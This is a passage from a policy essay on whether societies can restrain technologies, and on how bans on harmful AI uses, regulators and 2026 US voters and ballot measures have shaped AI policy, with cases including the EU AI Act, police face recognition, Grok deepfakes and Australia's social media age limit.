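| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and reactions to accidents |
| Challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

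In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, instead of waiting for some of them to catch the disease. Heninger estimates that this could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. No one ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines. The estimate is uncertain, because a trial on healthy young volunteers would have provided little evidence of how well a vaccine protects older people, and regulators might have waited for larger trials anyway.

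AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from the three cases. Social norms, especially those backed by enforceable rules, can discourage people from using a valuable technology. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing as well as pay a fine. Scientists have unusual influence early on, because their communities are small and officials and the public defer to them. Limits on use can also slow development, because manufacturers learn by making things. If each doubling of total output cuts costs by 20%, ten doublings cut them by almost 90%, but a country that stops building reactors stops making these savings.

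The same summary contains a serious doubt about all three cases. It's unclear who could have captured the value, so the real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. If an American utility replaces a coal plant with a reactor, its neighbours breathe cleaner air but don't pay the utility for it. Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines by finishing two months earlier, since demand was going to exceed supply for a long time.

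Geoengineering has the largest gap between what the world would gain and what any single actor would gain. The world might gain trillions of dollars, but Heninger puts the net benefit for a single large country at around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total. An oil company would gain only marginally, and a coastal city could probably build a sea wall for less. A government therefore doesn't need exceptional self-restraint to turn down $10 billion a year and avoid a lot of diplomatic trouble.

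I think this doubt makes the trillion-dollar figures much less persuasive. It matters less for nuclear power, where customers would have received some of the savings through lower bills and governments had good reason to care about thousands of deaths. The situation is reversed for AI, because developers can charge for their models and expect to keep a large part of the value.

### The record of technologies that nobody built

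A handful of famous cases isn't enough to show how often societies hold back from a technology. The governance researcher Maas has collected about 160 possible cases. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including radiological weapons that would scatter "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet internet and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

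Technologies have been held back for very different reasons. Moral concern, treaties and public pressure explain a few cases, while high costs or rivalry between departments explain others. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for a long time because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

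Maas warns that we probably underestimate how common restraint is. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but a weapon that was planned and never built leaves at most a few papers in an archive. When a government drops a project for moral reasons, people also tend to assume afterwards that it would never have worked.

He is right about the missing records, but they weaken the evidence in both directions. Many of the projects on such a list were bad ideas. A reactor heavy enough to power an aircraft safely is impractical to fly, so cancelling it is little evidence of self-control. The list of 160 cases also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has made a comparable list of attempts at restraint that failed. The list's best use is to refute the claim that societies never turn down a technology that looked promising at the time, which it does easily.

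Maas himself does not expect AI to follow the pattern. He writes that countries and companies have found it easier to hold back without others doing the same when a technology needed years of work before it made money, when one institution controlled the project, or when the public disliked it. In 2022, he thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The public has since become more worried, but companies now make a great deal of money from AI at every stage of its development.

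### Do restrictions work only where there are substitutes?

Determinists can explain most of these successes by arguing that the restricted technologies had good substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues do for the limits on nuclear power. Without reactors, Italians could still burn gas and import nuclear electricity from France, but there is no good substitute for a nuclear bomb. If advanced AI is similarly hard to replace, the history of nuclear power offers little hope of stopping it.

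Having a substitute makes a technology easier to restrict, but it doesn't guarantee a restriction. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol could prevent engine knock, yet leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades because lead was cheaper and more profitable. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear ones.

Restrictions can also lead to substitutes. DuPont cut back its search for CFC replacements around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they seemed likely again. If governments had waited for good replacements before negotiating, they might have waited much longer.

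Nuclear weapons are a harder case for both sides. Sweden, South Korea and South Africa gave up something that has no military equivalent. A determinist can answer that they had other kinds of substitutes, since South Korea had an American promise of protection, Sweden could hope for American help in a war, and South Africa no longer faced the threat it had armed against. That is a fair reading of the history, but it stretches the meaning of "substitute". If an alliance or a change in the political climate counts, then diplomats can create substitutes, and the determinist has conceded that politics matters.

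These cases leave one part of the objection unanswered. In none of them did the whole world refuse, for decades, a technology that would have given a quick and decisive advantage to whoever went ahead with it. Cloning offers no such advantage, the benefits of geoengineering would be spread across the planet, and the major powers kept their nuclear weapons. The sample is small and Maas's missing records might contain an exception, but a permanent worldwide halt to advanced AI would have no clear precedent.

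Limits on particular uses of AI have much better prospects. A company that can't let software reject job applicants can have its staff read the applications, as before. A police force without face recognition can still rely on detectives to identify suspects. These substitutes may be slower and more expensive, but Germany and Italy accepted far larger costs when they gave up nuclear power.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

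AI differs from most of these technologies in ways that affect enforcement. The critics Hatz reviews point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. She replies that such differences can also be instructive, because they show where a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, several proposals treat advanced chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium, but that comparison is helpful only as long as developers need large numbers of chips.

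Whether a restriction holds also depends on how many actors could break it. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) cites a researcher who finds that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature. Copying a released AI model is much easier for a small group.

AI Impacts adds that people can tolerate more failure in some restrictions than in others. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that stops most plants achieves most of what they want. But if a single very powerful AI system could endanger everyone, stopping nine developers out of ten would not be nearly enough. For ordinary harms, such as unfair rejections by hiring software, a rule that most employers obey prevents most of the harm.

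The table lists six conditions that made earlier restrictions easier. None of them was essential in every case.

| Condition | Earlier cases | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes exist | Gas and coal could replace reactors, and new chemicals replaced CFCs | Yes for many uses, such as hiring and policing. No for the most capable models |
| Facilities are visible | Reactors take years to build in the open, while Soviet weapons laboratories passed as civilian ones | Partly. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they can't easily tell what it is computing |
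| There are few producers | A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs | Partly. Few companies lead, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, outside its maker's supervision |
| The harm is clear | Scientists could measure lead in blood and ozone over Antarctica | Yes for some uses, such as fraud. No for the largest risks, which experts dispute |
| A disaster triggers action | Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters against reactors | Not yet on that scale. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to open letters and voluntary promises |
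| Gains are not concentrated among those the rule restricts | The benefits of geoengineering would spread across the world | No. AI companies expect to keep much of the gain and can spend it on opposing the rules |

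## Do bans on harmful uses of AI hold in practice?

A ban on one use of AI needs no treaty with a rival country, and people can often do the same job another way. Such bans can still fail for more ordinary reasons. Suppose a country forbids employers to use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces. The ban changes what happens in an office only if four steps succeed:

1. Lawmakers define the use so that the law covers the harmful cases.
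2. Somebody detects the use.
3. Investigators identify who is responsible.
4. A regulator or court imposes a penalty that matters to that person or company.

If each of the four steps works for 70% of harmful cases, independently of the others, 24% of the cases end in a penalty (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If three steps always work and the fourth works for 5% of cases, 5% do.

### Where each step fails

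Bans usually fail when a harmful use falls just outside the legal definition. The EU bans emotion recognition at work, but under the European Commission's guidelines the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. An employer may still run software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a chatbot falls outside the act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. A chatbot that coached a teenager to starve herself could meet all three conditions.

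Violations are hardest to detect when the people affected don't know that anything happened. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software scored her face. The victim of a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image made with AI, is more likely to find out, though perhaps only after it has spread through her school.

Investigators can usually find a company that sells banned software, because it has a name, an address and customers. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home and posts the results from an anonymous account leaves few traces, and the model's maker has no record of the request.

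Even a well-known offender can escape the penalty. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a search engine for faces. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it at least €20 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that European law applies to it. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored its first order.

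### When does a penalty deter?

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will obey a ban if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this idea in 1968.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine under the EU's newest AI ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion a year could therefore be fined up to €700 million for a forbidden AI feature that would earn it an extra €50 million a year. The table compares this company with someone who earns €2,000 by selling fake nude pictures and would face a penalty of €20,000.

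| Case | Gain | Penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, one year, maximum fine | €50 million | €700 million | More than 7% |
| Company, three years, maximum fine | €150 million | €700 million | More than 21% |
| Company, three years, a tenth of the maximum | €150 million | €70 million | Impossible, because the gain exceeds the fine |
| Anonymous seller | €2,000 | €20,000 | More than 10% |

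The company's gain grows each year that an investigation lasts, while the maximum fine stays roughly the same. A slow regulator that imposes moderate fines may therefore deter nobody, even if it catches every offender. The table leaves out other reasons companies have to obey, such as the risk of losing customers or having to withdraw a product.

Penalties vary enormously. Australia's maximum for breaking its social media age limit was A$49.5 million at first, about an hour and a half of revenue for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. But Meta also agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over claims that it knowingly hooked children on its platforms, as Davy reported in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (2026). The settlement equals roughly a month of Meta's revenue.

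Raising the fine won't do much to deter anonymous sellers. If the police catch one in a thousand, the expected penalty is €20, and the fine would have to exceed €2 million to outweigh the gain. Few people who sell fake nudes could pay that. Many people who make these images want to humiliate a former partner or amuse their classmates rather than make money. A higher chance of being identified would probably deter them more than a harsher sentence, which fits what criminologists have generally found about other crimes.

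### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Lewis Silkin's *Prohibited practices and AI literacy requirements of EU AI Act now applicable* (2025) lists the original eight prohibitions, most of which have exceptions or conditions:

- harmful manipulation through subliminal or deceptive techniques
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
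- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in schools
- inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live face recognition by police in public places

The EU's bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but according to a European Commission report, the rules for enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states were still choosing the responsible authorities. The EU therefore had bans for eighteen months without a working system to enforce them.

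The Commission can now demand documents, test general-purpose models and order changes, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). But Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, and that national authorities will have to oversee most of the employers, schools and police forces that use AI. Four months of enforcement is too little to show how many of them comply.

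The police ban has a large gap because it covers only live identification, with exceptions for serious threats, missing people and suspects in major crimes. Police may still search recorded footage for a face, which the act treats as a "high-risk" use that needs safeguards. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. Until then, older privacy law provides the main limits on such searches.

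### Police face recognition in American cities

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. Police found two ways around these bans.

One way police got around local bans on facial recognition was to ask another agency to run the search. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the city's ban, though the police department said none had produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a nearby force. San Francisco's department admitted that its requests broke the city's rule, but the city imposed no consequences.

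The other workaround was to rely on a private group. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020, then relaxed the rule in 2022 to let officers use it to look for suspects in violent crimes. The Post found in 2025 that a local charity, Project NOLA, was running more than 200 cameras with face recognition and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief paused them shortly before the story appeared.

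Journalists uncovered both workarounds, largely through public records, so there are probably others that nobody has found. But the San Francisco ban may still have prevented most searches. In 2019, police in New York, which has almost ten times as many people, handled 9,850 requests for face searches. At that rate, San Francisco's police would have made about 1,000 searches a year. Even if they made twenty secret requests for each one the Post found, the total would be about a hundred in five years.

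### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok affair

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Platforms must also remove a reported image and any copies within 48 hours, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Victims can report a platform that fails to do so to the FTC, whose *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how.

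The duty to remove images took effect in May 2026, and Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The 48-hour deadline doesn't show how quickly platforms act, and it starts only when a victim makes a valid request, by which time strangers may have saved the picture.

Rules on removing images also do little to stop people making them. In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs, including children, or put them in bikinis. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people appeared to be women.

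On 12 January 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Within days, X promised that Grok would stop undressing real people wherever this was illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*).

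So regulators and public anger brought a quick but incomplete improvement before anyone had imposed a fine. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit fakes still on Grok's platform.

The legal process was much slower. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it. Ofcom has had clearer results with smaller companies. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering an information request, and the site introduced the checks.

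The EU responded to such tools with a new ban. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material.

### Australia's age limit

The best measurements of a recent technology ban come from Australia. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms there have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. An age limit for AI chatbots would raise many of the same problems.

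The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. That sounds like a triumph, since it is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15. But many of these accounts were probably duplicates or unused. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children before the ban and again three months into it, and found a much smaller effect:

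| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The share of Australian children with social media accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using social media fell by only about a twentieth, partly because the law doesn't stop children watching videos without an account. A British study similarly found that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still on social media after three months, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026).

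Most children didn't need elaborate workarounds to keep their accounts. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), 50.2% of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Claiming to be at least 16 was also common (37.1%). eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* adds that some platforms let children repeat an age test until they passed.

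The regulator knew about these failures by March. But it cannot issue fines itself, as the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told senators in eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. It has to prove in court that a platform lacked reasonable systems, and showing that children have accounts is not enough. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and give the commissioner stronger powers to demand evidence, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). As of 20 October, she was preparing a case involving five services but had not filed it, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026).

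Large companies can also make enforcement expensive. The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* reported that X had brought six cases against eSafety, and eSafety had brought two against X. A court had just ordered X to pay A$650,000 in a dispute over a 2023 notice.

### The model, the service and the user

Lawmakers and companies can try to stop a harmful use when developers build the model, when a company offers it as a service, or when somebody uses it.

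| Point of control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everyone who runs the model as released, including anonymous people | People who retrain the model or choose another one |
| Service | Casual users, whose requests the company can block and record | People who run models at home or use a service abroad |
| User | Deliberate offenders, whichever tool they used | Anyone the police can't identify or reach, and all the harm already done |

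The Chinese company Moonshot tried the first approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files it released to the public in November 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far more dangerous than its predecessor, which had scored 33%, presumably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of the missing material. Removing the material may also have made Kimi less useful to people who defend networks.

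Removing a narrower ability can work better, but only for people who use the new model. In 2022 Stability AI filtered most nude pictures out of the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users disliked the result and kept using the previous version, which the company could no longer withdraw.

Services are the easiest point to control. X could change Grok for all its users at once, without anyone having to find them. A service also has information about its customers that helps the police. X's own reports led the police to several of the people arrested for making child abuse images with Grok, according to *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026). But a company that profits from a feature has a reason to blame its users instead of removing the feature. Musk at first responded to the scandal by warning that anyone who made illegal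 images would "suffer consequences".

Companies also try to pass the job of checking users' ages to one another. Meta wants operating systems or app stores to check ages once for all apps. This would suit Meta, but could also be more consistent than leaving every platform to guess. Meta itself uses AI, among other methods, to scan posts for clues such as birthday parties and school grades.

### Objections to use bans

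Critics often accept that a use is harmful but think the law against it covers too much. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) agreed with xAI that the law was far too broad and violated free speech, though he thinks people should shun both nudification apps and Grok's use of them. A skilled person can make a fake nude image of someone with an ordinary photo editor, so a law that targets tools for what they could do would cover a lot of harmless software.

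The EU's wording is narrower, because it requires a realistic image, an identifiable person and a lack of consent. But a service can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, so cautious companies will probably refuse all such requests, including a few from consenting adults. That seems a small loss compared with the harm to victims.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act can suppress lawful speech because platforms risk a penalty for leaving up a reported image but almost nothing for deleting a lawful one. Someone could therefore get a news photograph or satirical picture removed by filing a false complaint. The act gives the person who posted the image no formal way to appeal. Adding an appeal process would fix part of the problem, but it could also prolong the ordeal for real victims.

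Reddit and an advocacy group have asked Australia's highest court to strike down the country's social media age limit, arguing that it restricts protected speech. The government replied that the law was a modest way to reduce harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). Children can still read and watch a great deal without an account, which makes the law easier to defend in court but less effective.

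Bans can also remove benefits. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that reviews have found only small links between social media use and adolescents' mental health, and that many adolescents consider social media critical to their social lives. eSafety found little change in children's wellbeing after three months, but this is weak evidence about whether social media harms them, because most of the children surveyed were still using it.

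Face recognition has benefits too, such as identifying a murderer from a video. Lawmakers can keep some of these benefits by allowing searches with a judge's permission. But each exception makes violations harder to detect, because an outsider who learns of a search can't tell whether it was permitted.

Finally, people may move to services the law doesn't cover. In Australia, the first such move was brief. Government papers in eSafety's *Log 201 Document Set* (2026) show that Bluesky, a smaller network, had 1,571 downloads in the first week of December and 136 in the last two weeks. Children later spent more time on messaging apps and online games, and the share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The share using Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, though eSafety considers Reddit subject to the ban.

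The makers of nudify apps can move abroad to escape a ban. But reaching such a site takes some effort, and governments can press the companies that provide its hosting, payments and advertising. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. Some of their customers surely switched to other sites, but probably not all did.

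### When is a leaky ban worth having?

A ban that some people evade is still worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the burdens it imposes, including those on people who obey it. Suppose people make 1,000 sexual deepfakes a month in a country, and a ban stops 600 of them. The victims of the other 400 are no better off, but they are no worse off than before, and hardly anyone has lost anything of value.

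Bans that some people can evade are most useful against harms that many people cause casually. If a ban removes apps that generate fake nude images, a schoolboy who would have used one on a photo of a classmate might not bother to install an open-weight model instead. A determined stalker would, but the ban would at least give the police grounds to arrest him if they found out.

A ban can also change what people consider normal. Australia's government has compared its age limit to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink, but few people conclude that shops should be allowed to sell them alcohol. The survey gives this argument some support. Children became less likely to think that everyone their age was on social media, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with other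 parents fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. But shops usually ask young customers for proof of age, whereas half the children who kept their accounts said the platform hadn't asked them.

A ban that only partly works can do harm if people believe it works fully. Among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who didn't know their children had used it rose from 23.3% before Australia's ban to 33.3% three months after the ban began. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have stopped checking because they thought the law had dealt with the problem. A government can reduce this danger by publishing how well a ban is working, as eSafety does, even if the figures are embarrassing.

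## Can voters change AI policy?

Voters can change AI policy through elections only if enough of them let AI affect their votes and candidates disagree about it. The winners must then pass a law, and courts and higher levels of government must let it stand. Voters can skip most of these steps where the law lets them decide an issue directly, as people in dozens of American towns did in November 2026.

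### What Americans want

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre, asked 2,140 American adults whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

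The pollsters also asked how important various aims should be to the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

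People rated each aim separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Gallup did present a tradeoff in 2025, when it asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty per cent said yes, and only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But respondents weren't told whether slower development would mean going without a cancer drug or a slightly better chatbot. People also answer polls before they have heard the arguments, a weakness that citizens' assemblies try to correct.

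Voters' answers change much more when the downsides are local. Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Trump's supporters show a similar pattern. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home.

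### How much did AI matter to voters?

People can hold a view without voting on it. Estimates of the share of voters to whom AI or data centres mattered in the midterm congressional elections of 3 November 2026 range from 1% to 57%. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects most of the figures below. The others come from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

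| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC exit poll | How important were AI and data centres in your vote for Congress? | 56% said crucial or major |
| TrueDot, other half | Did candidates' positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% said they had an influence |
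| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centres? | About 25% said crucial |
| TrueDot | Which of 15 issues mattered most to your vote? | 3% chose data centres |
| NBC, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove your vote? | 1% chose AI |

TrueDot's two versions are the most informative. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the lower figure, but TrueDot split its 1,952 registered voters at random, so the 24-point gap is mostly due to the wording. Many people will give something some credit if asked how much it mattered, but fewer will if they can first say that it didn't matter.

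PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that the poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, but even a sample that large can't correct for a question that invites people to exaggerate. Questions about the single most important issue have the opposite fault, because they miss other issues that could change a person's vote. Somebody who cares most about the cost of living might still vote against a candidate who welcomed a data centre, especially if she expects it to raise her electricity bill. Reason makes this point about the 3% in NBC's October poll.

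The best evidence that opposition to data centres often didn't change votes comes from Republicans. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of them opposed a data centre in their community, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

Local ballots gave people a more direct way to act on this opposition. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 measures about data centres on 3 November. Voters took the restrictive side on 40 of them. They approved 27 measures, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a review requirement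 for large industrial projects.

Lundry counts 47 measures, 46 of which had restrictive results. Much of the difference from Bonatesta's count seems to lie in Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and pauses and Bonatesta lists three moratoriums. The margins were large by either count. Across Lundry's measures, about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes went to the restrictive side.

Voters can overrule officials, as they did in Wilmington, Ohio. In February the city council passed four measures rezoning about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezonings anyway.

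Wording mattered on the ballots too. The restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres in their area, but 51% on procedural rules that didn't mention them. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for public votes on large developments with only 55%. It is easier to mobilise people against a visible building than for a process, which puts most AI regulation at a disadvantage because it consists largely of process.

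Many of these towns voted because residents were already fighting a project, so they were not a random sample of the country. But the results fit wider polls. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. In the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

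Citizens can clearly influence local institutions, even when rich companies oppose them. But in these cases they decided where companies may build data centres, not how anyone may use AI. An employer in Wilmington can still reject job applicants with software that runs in another state. If enough towns refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and AI development might slow down, but a developer that loses one vote can usually try another town.

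The votes are also a poor guide to what people think about AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a national AP-NORC poll in which 53% of Americans were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A town could therefore get cheaper electricity and cleaner air by voting no, without addressing any other question about AI.

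### Did AI decide any races for office?

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom her advertisements called "Data Center Darline". Democrats whose platforms strongly opposed data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

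But Democrats did well almost everywhere, gaining more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. In NBC's exit poll, about 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and almost as many said the same about the cost of living. Husted and Graham might have lost even if nobody had mentioned data centres.

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans listed as defeated in its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) were boosters. That is striking only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats, and Newsweek doesn't give that figure. A useful test would compare boosters with sceptical Republicans in similar districts.

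Some evidence points in the other direction. Reason magazine cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggests that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because Republicans had turned against the centres too. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to run such ads.

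If the first explanation is right, voters had an effect before they voted. Mills reports that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. A politician who changes position because he fears losing is responding to voters, but this influence doesn't appear in the election results.

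The parties gave voters less choice on the rest of AI policy. By Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. Choosing a party was rarely a way to vote for independent audits of AI companies. The public seems to have noticed, since in Labow's figures 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither could do a good job.

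### What the super PACs bought

A super PAC is a US political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Published totals for AI spending in the midterms differ by a factor of more than three, mainly because some include cryptocurrency funds. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for the two industries together, including $170 million from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

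That matches the $79 million in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which uses White's tracker. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million from a different tracker, perhaps because the two trackers include slightly different funds. Smaller figures often cover only part of the campaign. For example, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates.

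Of the $72.3 million, funds that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and funds that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The largest network favouring light regulation, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers gave to the Public First network, which favours stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in that network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

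Critics see Anthropic's support for regulation as self-interest. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accuses the company of using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei replies that the company favours exemptions for smaller companies. Exemptions address part of this criticism, but a company that helps write the rules can still benefit from them. A victory for Public First would therefore not necessarily serve ordinary voters, even when most of them want regulation.

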